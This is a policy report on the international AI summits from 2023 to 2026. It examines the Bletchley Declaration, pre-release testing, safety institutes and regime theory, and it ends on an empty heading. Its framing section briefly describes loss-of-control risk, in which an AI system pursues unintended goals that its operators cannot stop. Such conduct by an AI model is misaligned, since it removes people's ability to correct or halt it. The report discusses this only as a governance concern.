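# International AI Summits, 2023 to 2026: Forecasts of Lasting Safety Cooperation and What Happened

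## The summit series and what would count as a lasting regime

At the international AI summits, heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates plan to host in 2027 and 2028. No treaty set up the series and no organisation owns it, but many people expected it to grow into lasting cooperation on the dangers of the most capable systems. Whether it has done so depends a good deal on what "lasting cooperation" means.

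The British government focused its summit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that people build on them. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier when the delegates met at Bletchley Park but is now far behind it. Any rule that lists models by name therefore soon goes out of date, and if a rule uses a threshold, somebody has to keep updating it.

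Frontier risk is severe harm that the most capable AI models could cause or enable. The usual examples are help with making a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, and loss of human control, in which a system pursues a goal its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. The term leaves out much of what worries people about AI, including biased hiring software, faked videos and lost jobs. A government can reasonably care more about those problems, so what the summits should cover was always open to argument.

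Governments took up frontier risk in 2023 because the technology had suddenly become visible. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made AI a priority of his government, and by June Britain had announced it would host a summit that autumn. Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an order requiring developers to share safety results with the US government. Governments also had a reason to meet internationally, because people anywhere can use a model trained in one country, and a country that slows its own developers may hand the lead to a rival.

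Each host has picked its own name and theme.

| Date | Host | Official name | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Safety risks of frontier AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Public interest AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
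| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | People, planet and progress |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit | Bridging Innovation and Trust |
| 2028 (planned) | United Arab Emirates | AI Summit (no fuller name yet) | None announced with the hosting decision |

The Geneva entry is based on the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the 2028 entry is based on *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM. The gap between meetings has grown each time, from under seven months between Bletchley Park and Seoul to a planned sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva.

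Countries volunteer to host the summits. By January 2026 the Swiss government had secured the money and finished its preparations, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), but it left the final decision to the New Delhi summit the following month. President Guy Parmelin announced there that Switzerland would host the next one, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about 6 million Swiss francs. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) called the series an "improvised sequence of summits" and said its organisers had to examine who hosts, what kind of secretariat there is, who takes part, who sets the agenda and how often the summits are held.

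A treaty body's founding text settles most of those questions. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, has members who ratified an agreement, a permanent staff, and a dispute procedure that does not depend on the losing country's goodwill. Under its rules, a dispute panel's report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. A summit has none of these features. Afterwards, the host's team disbands or turns to other work, and the next host can start over.

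### What a regime is

Political scientists call cooperation that outlasts a single meeting a regime. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined an international regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, on which participants' expectations converge in a given area of international relations. He defined each of the four parts separately, and invented examples from AI make them easier to tell apart.

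Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right, such as the belief that a highly capable model can do severe harm across borders. Norms are standards of behaviour in the form of rights and obligations, such as a state's obligation to warn its neighbours when it learns of such a danger. Rules are specific instructions, such as a requirement that developers test any model above a certain size before release and send the results to a named office. Decision-making procedures are the practices for making and carrying out collective choices, such as meeting every spring and allowing members to change the size limit by a two-thirds vote. Expectations converge when each government plans on the assumption that the others will act in line with these principles, norms, rules and procedures.

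Krasner distinguished regimes from agreements, which are often "one-shot" arrangements. A regime makes further agreements easier and does not change with every shift in power or interest. He took an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In the Korean War, both sides observed limits such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Jervis did not count these limits as a regime because they rested on short-term calculation, and behaviour changed when the calculation did.

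His account of change is also useful for judging a series of summits. New rules and procedures that serve the same principles and norms are a change within a regime, but if the principles and norms themselves change, the result is a different regime or none. A regime weakens when its parts stop fitting together or when practice drifts away from them. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken the regime that protects embassies, but their secrecy is a sign that the norm still stands. Groups acting with the Iranian government's approval challenged the regime itself when they seized American diplomats. Similarly, a summit that replaces one testing rule with another has changed little, while a summit that stops treating frontier risk as a shared problem has changed a great deal, even if the event looks the same.

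Susan Strange, writing in the same journal issue, argued that power and interest are the real causes of what states do, and that regimes are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or national interest shifts. The WTO's later history partly supports her. Its appeals body could no longer hear cases after December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Most of the other contributors held that regimes matter under restrictive conditions, mainly where states acting separately produce a result they all dislike. Krasner wrote that regimes cannot be relevant where states care only about staying ahead of one another, and Jervis noted that few existed in security for roughly that reason. How far cooperation on frontier AI can go therefore depends partly on whether Washington and Beijing see a shared danger or a race.

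### Soft law and binding law

Everything that governments have endorsed at the summits is a declaration, including the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union supported in 2023. These declarations are political texts and create no legal duty. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* entry likewise describes declarations by international organs as statements of intent without binding obligations. A summit is not even an organ, since it has no legal existence between meetings.

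Lawyers and political scientists classify such texts as soft law. Guzman and Meyer observed in *International Soft Law* (2010) that scholars had used the concept for years without reaching consensus on it. Some lawyers only distinguish texts that bind from texts that do not. A more informative approach grades an arrangement on three scales. Obligation is how far the parties are legally bound, precision is how exactly the text defines what they must do, and delegation is how much authority they have given a third party to interpret the rules, settle disputes or make new rules. Hard law scores high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation, and soft law covers the weaker combinations. WTO rules rank near the top of every scale, while a declaration that calls for "safe and responsible AI" and appoints nobody to judge what that means ranks near the bottom.

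Governments often choose soft law deliberately. It is quicker to negotiate, limits sovereignty less, leaves room for countries with different aims, and can be revised as people learn more, which matters a lot when the technology changes every few months. It can also become binding over time. The Montreal Protocol, which cut the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, is binding and precise and has its own review system, and many environmental agreements like it grew out of political statements with no legal force. But soft law does not always lead to a treaty. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat the two as alternatives, complements and sometimes antagonists.

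A regime does not have to be a treaty, so the absence of an AI treaty does not settle whether an AI regime exists. Levy, Young and Zürn, surveying research on the subject, described regimes as mixtures of informal and formal principles and norms with specific rules and procedures. The environmental field has the richest record of regimes, and according to the same survey, nearly all of them include at least one formal agreement.

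### Why perfect compliance can mean very little

The number of voluntary promises that signatories kept can be a misleading measure of cooperation, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were replying to scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, that punishment has little to do with it, and that occasional failures come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances.

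Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect to break. They gave the example of a school board member who hears equally few wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that the orchestra with less rehearsal may have switched to easier music. They therefore proposed looking at the depth of cooperation, which in practice means how far an agreement requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it.

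Suppose ten AI companies pledge to test every new model for four weeks before release, but all ten already test for six weeks because faulty products lose them customers. A year later, an auditor finds that every company has complied. The pledge still has zero depth, because it has not led to any additional testing.

Now suppose the pledge is for twelve weeks. The six additional weeks cost a company 6 units of profit, and the safer model is worth 1 unit to each of the ten companies, since an accident at one would hurt them all. If everyone complies, each gains 10, pays 6 and ends up 4 ahead. A company that skips the extra testing while the other nine do it gains 9 and pays nothing, which leaves it 5 units better off than if it had complied. If they all reason that way, each ends up with 0. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

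If six companies comply and four cheat, compliance drops to 60 per cent, but six companies are now testing for twice as long, and the ten together are 24 units better off than under the pledge that everyone kept. However, each honest company gives up 6 units to gain 6 and would do better by dropping out. A threat could deter cheating. If any cheating led all the others to abandon the extra tests for the next two models, the cheat would gain 5 units once and lose 4 twice. The threat works only if somebody can find out who skipped the tests.

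Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and found that deeper agreements need more enforcement. A treaty to cut the tariffs by 5 per cent survives if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

The historical cases they collected mostly fit their argument. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number the two sides already had or were building. Its successor, SALT II, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They considered even the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious but had no effective enforcement, and it was violated more than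 any other arms control agreement. One Japanese battleship weighed 95 per cent more than Japan had announced. In trade and European integration, where cooperation did deepen, enforcement grew with it.

Downs and colleagues partly conceded the argument's limits. If real prisoners' dilemmas are rarer than game theorists suppose, it "fizzles". The missile and troop reductions at the end of the Cold War are a possible counterexample, because they were deep but had little enforcement. The reply that one of the parties was collapsing as a political system is plausible but hard to test. Depth is also an estimate, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggested comparing the agreement with the situation on the day of signing or the trend leading up to it. For a company's safety pledge, that means finding out what the company was already doing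 when it signed. A shallow pledge may still prevent backsliding or bring in a company that was doing less than the rest.

### Five tests

"Did the summits last?" runs together several questions that can have different answers. Five tests keep them apart.

*Continuity* is the simplest test. A series passes if the meetings continue through changes of government and fashion, with each new host in place before the previous one steps down. It fails if no country volunteers to host, or if the meetings are absorbed into another conference.

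The *agenda* test is whether frontier risk stays central. The series passes only if the main sessions and the declaration deal with severe harms from the most capable models, though they can cover other subjects too. It fails if frontier risk shrinks to one panel among dozens or a phrase in the preamble. In Krasner's terms, this test concerns principles and norms, so failing it means the regime itself has changed.

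*Participation* means that the United States, China and the United Kingdom attend and sign. The first two are home to most of the leading developers, and the third started the series. Participation fails if any of the three stays away, or attends but refuses to sign. A full set of signatures is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems, though, because the easiest way to get everyone to sign is to remove any demanding commitments from the text.

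*Delivery* is the test of whether promises are specific, kept and checked. "We will publish by February the level of risk at which we would stop development" can pass if the company publishes that level on time and an outsider verifies it. "We will promote trustworthy AI" cannot pass because nothing would count as breaking it. Depth matters here too, so a promise to continue existing practice is a very weak pass, even if the signatory keeps it.

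*Institutions* are bodies whose staff, money and mandate continue between summits. An international secretariat would most clearly meet this criterion. A national safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced models, meets it partially, because it survives a change of summit host but might not survive a change of government at home. If every host builds its own team and then disbands it, the series fails the criterion.

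A series can pass some of these tests and fail others, as older regimes have done for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, would pass on continuity, agenda and participation. It ran from 1948 to the mid-1990s and kept to its subject, and the big trading powers took part throughout. It would score much lower on delivery and institutions. Its members often broke its rules on sugar, beef, oilseeds and much else, either party to a dispute could veto the panel's findings, and members used sanctions only once. These weaknesses lasted until the members agreed to replace it.

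## What was agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023

On 4 September 2023, two months before the summit, the UK government published its five objectives. It wanted participants to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, agree a process for further international collaboration, and work out what individual organisations should do about safety. It also wanted them to find areas for joint research, such as how to evaluate what models can do, and to show how safe development would let people across the world use AI for good. Only the second objective, the "forward process", called for something that would continue after the summit.

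The UK government kept the summit's subject narrow on purpose. Its *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) named two dangers, deliberate misuse of AI models and loss of control over them. Officials left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and to forums that already dealt with them, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe.

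The organisers also wanted a small meeting. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who prepared the summit with the former diplomat Jonathan Black, expected about 100 people, but about 150 came. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 27 foreign governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and seven multilateral bodies such as the United Nations. Half of the 40 companies and industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent were also on the list.

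On the first day, ministers, company staff, academics and campaigners met in eight roundtables. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023), four dealt with risks and four with what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. On the second day, Sunak led two smaller sessions while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met other ministers. The National (2023) reported that the first of Sunak's sessions was for senior figures from governments and international bodies. In the second, the leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI joined them to discuss state-backed testing of models before release.

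The public could watch the keynote speeches online, but most of the debate took place in private, as Data Center Dynamics noted. The roundtables are known mainly from short summaries that do not record who argued what. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023) reports that the group on loss of control accepted that existing models posed no existential risk. The group found too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future models, and suggested that greater restrictions or "potentially even a pause" in some frontier development might be suitable. No government adopted that idea at the summit, and the British government published the summaries with a note that they were not its policy.

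### The dispute over inviting China

James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, confirmed in September that Britain had invited China. He argued that the government could not protect the public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading countries in the field, as VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reported. His confirmation came just after news that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China, which the researcher denied. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of Sunak's Conservative Party, objected that China was not part of the "free world", according to HuffPost UK. Japan, a British ally, thought it too early to include China in top-level talks before the G7 group of rich democracies had reached some consensus, according to a Nikkei report that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed.

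A week before the summit, Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person" expected it to abide by anything agreed at such a summit (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). Sunak answered that a serious strategy had to include trying to involve every leading AI country, even if inviting China was not the easy choice. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who usually wanted a tougher line on Beijing, broadly supported Sunak. Seely accepted the risk that China would learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to exclude it before talks had started.

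The text China endorsed required so little that China could hardly break it. Truss's objection would have had more force against an agreement that relied on China to keep its word.

Beijing had reservations too. The United States had tightened controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October. A day later President Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which he called for cooperation and opposed "unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, still treated a last-minute withdrawal as possible.

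China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening session. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that his delegation wanted developing countries to have more say in governing AI. Britain planned to keep China to the first day and reserve the second for "like-minded" countries. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. Wu did not appear in the second day's handshakes or photographs, but on 3 November his ministry announced that he had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023). A British spokesperson declined to comment on which countries had taken part. By the participation test, China's attendance was a qualified success, because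 the host hid part of it.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not join the Declaration until 23 October 2024.

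The text begins with the benefits of AI, then acknowledges risks in everyday uses such as housing, employment and justice. On frontier AI, the governments wrote that substantial risks might arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what people want. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. They wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

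Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak was pressing other countries to accept the words "catastrophic harm". The declaration did include "catastrophic", though qualified by "potential" and "even". This was still an achievement, because the United States and China had agreed to the same description of the danger, and Krasner's first component of a regime is a shared belief about facts and causes.

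In the Bletchley Declaration, governments affirmed that companies developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. The Declaration names no companies and sets no deadlines or minimum content for these plans, so a company could claim to have followed this encouragement by publishing a single vague page.

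The governments left national policy largely to each state. The first item on the Declaration's agenda is to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies", with governments collaborating "as appropriate" and acknowledging that approaches may differ according to national circumstances and laws. The governments also wrote that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The EU could therefore continue with its AI Act, the United States with voluntary measures and President Biden's executive order, and China with its own rules, all while complying with the Declaration. This part of the text has almost no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense, which is how far an agreement moves states from what they would have done without it.

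The governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation through existing forums and future AI Safety Summits. They gave a date for only one future step, in the declaration's last sentence, where they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

### Testing before release

On the second day, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" for governments and companies to jointly test new models before release, according to Reuters. The document behind the announcement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is worded more cautiously.

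Ten countries and the EU took part in the session on safety testing: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All of them "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. The governments acknowledged that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models built in their countries, before and after deployment. They planned to invest in public testing capability "depending on their circumstances", share results where they could do so safely, and work towards common testing methods.

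The statement was a loose plan for governments, and the companies did not promise in it to hand over any models. That promise appears in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which reports that the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. It also welcomes commitments to let the new British institute test models before deployment. The public has the companies' promise only in the host's words, and it does not specify which models testers would see, how long they would have, whether they could examine a version without safeguards, or what would happen if they found something alarming. Information Age reported in *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* that companies had signed a non-binding agreement to let government regulators inspect their technology, but the statement gives no regulator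 that power.

China did not back the statement, and its technology ministry declined to tell Reuters why. The wording may be part of the reason, since the governments said they would evaluate models together with "other governments with aligned interests", which did not obviously include Beijing. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent was among the ten companies. Both leading AI powers therefore agreed on the danger, but the only plan to address it in the companies' laboratories covered just the United States and its partners.

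### Institutes, a scientific report and the next hosts

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the summit's final day, by converting the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team it had been building for four months. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. The institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. It came closest of anything announced that week to passing the institutions test, but it was a national decision that Sunak had announced the week before, so other governments had nothing to agree to.

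Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told the summit on 1 November that the United States would launch its own institute, and she committed it to a formal partnership with the British one, Reuters reported. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* also described the institute as planned. It would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and its work would include standards for testing models and test environments for researchers, according to MeriTalk. The academic commentary *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) stated that the two countries had already signed bilateral agreements on safety, but in the remarks Reuters reported, Raimondo only committed to making one.

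All the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which later became the International AI Safety Report. The British government had already commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set unusually clear terms. The writers would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, a panel of national representatives would advise them, and they would publish before the next summit, a few months later.

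Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies on 27 October, before the summit, at the British government's encouragement. Outsiders could therefore read and compare them. Mistral and xAI took part in the testing statement but were not among these seven companies. It is hard to know whether the summit changed how the companies worked or only led them to write down what they already did. The roundtable on developers, which Donelan chaired, concluded that company policies needed to go further, in "months, not years", and could not replace government standards and regulation.

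South Korea agreed to co-host what British officials called a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France was to host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. The Seoul summit took place roughly on schedule, and the Paris summit about three months late. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners also announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa.

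### What the participants put off

The summit set no rules for AI developers. The roundtable on developers was scheduled to discuss risk thresholds, but the summit did not set a level of capability or training computing power at which a company would have to stop or take further action. Britain offered to provide a secretariat for the scientific report, but the summits themselves had none. Nobody was responsible for checking whether governments or companies did what they had announced.

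In the Chair's Summary, British officials listed "more ambitious policies" that participants had discussed and would return to at later summits. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some proposed that governments should, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before deployment. Others wanted governments to test models early in training. Participants also discussed standards for how often a model may fail, based on reproducible measurements. The summary records agreement that common, scientifically measurable safety standards were needed, but it does not name a body to write them or set a date.

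### Criticism that week and the organisers' reply

Much of the criticism was about who and what the summit left out. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups called it a "missed opportunity", partly because it focused on speculative future risks over harms already happening. A post on the LSE blog said Sunak's agenda excluded, for example, the workers in Kenya who label data for AI systems. It also described a Google data centre in Chile that was expected to use 169 litres of water a second in an area of severe drought. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, an Institute for Government comment published the week before the summit, reported complaints about a narrow guest list and a doom-laden focus, but credited Sunak with trying to lead. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticised the lack of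 steps towards regulation.

Clifford attributed the short guest list to the size of the venue and the wish for a focused agenda, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Before the summit, the government held workshops with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, and promised to use the results in its planning. The guest list was less lopsided than some critics implied. Universities, think tanks and campaign groups outnumbered companies, and they included the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. But the list included no trade union, even though the effect of AI on jobs was one of the main public worries.

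The organisers said that they did not mean to minimise present harms and that other forums were already dealing with them. They also held a roundtable on these harms, where participants described known societal risks as an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". On the second day, ministers worried about deepfakes in the coming year's elections. Leaving present harms mainly to other forums was reasonable for a two-day meeting, since covering everything would have left less time for the dangers that no other forum had taken up. But the critics were right about the result. The governments affirmed in the Declaration that it was urgent to address bias, privacy and fairness, but both items on their agenda for action concerned frontier risk.

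## What people expected Bletchley to lead to

The Bletchley Declaration committed governments to little beyond meeting again, so its importance depended on what came next. In 2023, ministers, executives, researchers and campaigners published hopes, proposals and predictions about what would follow. Later events can prove only the predictions wrong. Most of the hopeful writing that year consisted of hopes and proposals, which are easy to misremember as predictions. Somebody who called for a nuclear-style inspectorate, for example, may have doubted that governments would ever build one.

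### What Sunak's government hoped for

Rishi Sunak's first stated hopes for the summit were modest. On 26 October, a week before it began, he said he wanted delegates to agree on the dangers of AI and set up an international panel to study them (Sandle, 2023, *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks*, Reuters). He got the agreement and a looser version of the panel, a group of national nominees advising on one scientific report.

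Sunak (2023) went much further in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He called the meeting "only the beginning of the conversation", said that keeping AI safe required "an ongoing international process", and announced that Bletchley Park would be the first of a series of "international safety summits". He also said that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity", which is too vague to test. Stephen Hawking had said that AI was likely to be the best or worst thing to happen to humanity, and Sunak believed it could be the best "if we can sustain the collaboration" of those two days. This was a hope, and he did not say how likely governments were to sustain that collaboration.

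The speech also implied an order of events, with law last. Governments would first agree on the dangers, then keep that understanding current through Yoshua Bengio's report, then test new models through the safety institutes, and meet regularly to continue the work. At his press conference Sunak said that "binding requirements" would probably be needed, without saying when, but that for now it was better to move quickly without them, according to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

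The Independent likewise suggested that more countries would create institutes, and that a wider network of them could help lead to binding global rules.

The fullest version of this argument came almost a year later, in October 2024, after the Seoul summit. In Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, Meltzer and Triolo (2024) described how cooperation could develop through the institutes. Their prediction depended on governments agreeing on thresholds beyond which a risk was unacceptable, standards for testing, and a way to verify what companies had done to reduce the danger. The aim was a "largely voluntary" agreement, and they thought developments in American law would affect whether it became binding. They also called the process "somewhat fragile".

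### Proposals for a climate panel and a nuclear inspectorate

The proposal closest to what Britain did came from industry. On 19 October 2023 the Financial Times published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They wanted an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments without telling them what policy to adopt. They presented this as a first task for policymakers who had to learn how to govern the technology. National measures, they wrote, could "only go so far" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change*).

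Eight days later they published a longer version with five co-authors, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) gave the panel the job of assessing and validating scientific evidence to inform policymakers and the public. Governments would decide what to do with the information.

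The expectation behind this proposal is that governments which accept the same facts will find it easier to accept the same rules. Climate policy offers some support, since the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990 and governments adopted a framework treaty in 1992. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the same history as a warning. Governments had a respected scientific panel for more than thirty years and still, in his view, took too long to coordinate an effective response. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said, in DailyAI's *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023). According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he hoped for something like CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries run jointly, as well as a panel.

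Meltzer and Triolo raised the separate problem of speed. The climate changes slowly enough for a large panel to keep up, while AI developers release much stronger models within a year. Meltzer and Triolo recommended more frequent and less formal assessments.

Other proposals went well beyond assessment. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff inspect nuclear sites. The new agency would cover projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. As steps towards this, OpenAI's leaders expected companies to adopt some of the agency's likely requirements voluntarily, and individual governments then to impose them. In June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he would favour an agency modelled on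 the IAEA, but pointed out that only member states could create one.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) put more weight on enforcement in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. If a country failed to apply the agreed standards to its own developers, certified countries could refuse imports of goods made with its AI and stop exporting specialised chips to it. These trade restrictions would provide the penalty for cheating that Downs and colleagues identified as necessary for deep agreements. The proposal would also require a great deal from governments that had only just agreed to describe AI's potential harms as "catastrophic".

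Some campaigners thought that voters wanted stronger controls on AI than their governments did. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, cited YouGov polls of the British and American public in which 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 82 per cent preferred to slow its development. Its sources for these figures were two campaign groups, and people who support a watchdog in a poll may still vote on other issues.

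All these plans were answers to the question of what governments should build. None of them put a probability on governments building it.

### The doubts

The simplest doubt concerned the United States and China. Liz Truss expected China to ignore anything it signed. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government a few days after the summit, Gill (2023) judged the announcements to be at the "upper end of plausible outcomes". But he thought Britain had only a small chance of leading the development of a regime that included both China and the United States, home to most of the leading companies, and that British influence might already have peaked. He was fairly hopeful about regulation, because he thought voluntary arrangements could quickly become legal requirements in the United States and Europe.

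How far rivalry would block agreement depended on its cause. Noema magazine described the US-China "AI arms race" as a story that both countries were now building into policy. It contrasted this with one paper's view that a global agreement was achievable, because mistrust between cultures came more often from misunderstanding than from fundamental disagreement. If that view is right, meetings help because delegates can clear up misunderstandings. If the two countries want incompatible things, as Susan Strange's account of power and interest would suggest, more meetings will not change much.

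Other doubts concerned the companies. Gill called geopolitics "perhaps a sideshow", because technical and commercial forces were driving AI forward and governments were still catching up. On the day Sunak announced the testing agreement, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. IoT World Today's *5 Takeaways From UK AI Safety Summit* included the reaction that announcing an intention to collaborate "does not guarantee collaboration or concrete outcomes".

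There was already a little evidence that a company's public promise could leave most of the work still to do. In June 2023 several large companies promised the British government early and deeper access to their models. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary on the event, quotes the government's Frontier AI Taskforce as writing months later that it had been working with the companies since then "to secure this model access". Negotiating the details of access takes time, so the delay does not show bad faith.

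A third group objected to the subject of the summit. In September Matt Davies and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that reaching consensus would "not be easy". Their *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (2023) included bias as well as misuse among the risks that mattered. Natasha McCarthy of the Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the summit but wanted action on "the real short-term risks that AI already poses" as well as longer-term ones (*Academy responds to Prime Minister's speech on AI*). Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, argued that extrapolation often gives results no better than random, so he doubted that thinking about long-term risks would achieve much (University of Oxford, *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech*, 2023). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held that current AI risks did not call for such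 urgent measures, according to VentureBeat's *AI godfathers Bengio and Hinton*.

These critics would have judged the later summits differently from Sunak. If a host moved the programme from frontier risk towards jobs, bias or public services, the series would fail the agenda test, but many of them would have called the change an improvement. Gill and Truss accepted the aim but doubted that governments could achieve it, while LeCun and Tarassenko doubted the aim itself and might have seen even a successful frontier-risk regime as wasted effort.

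### Guest's argument about risk awareness

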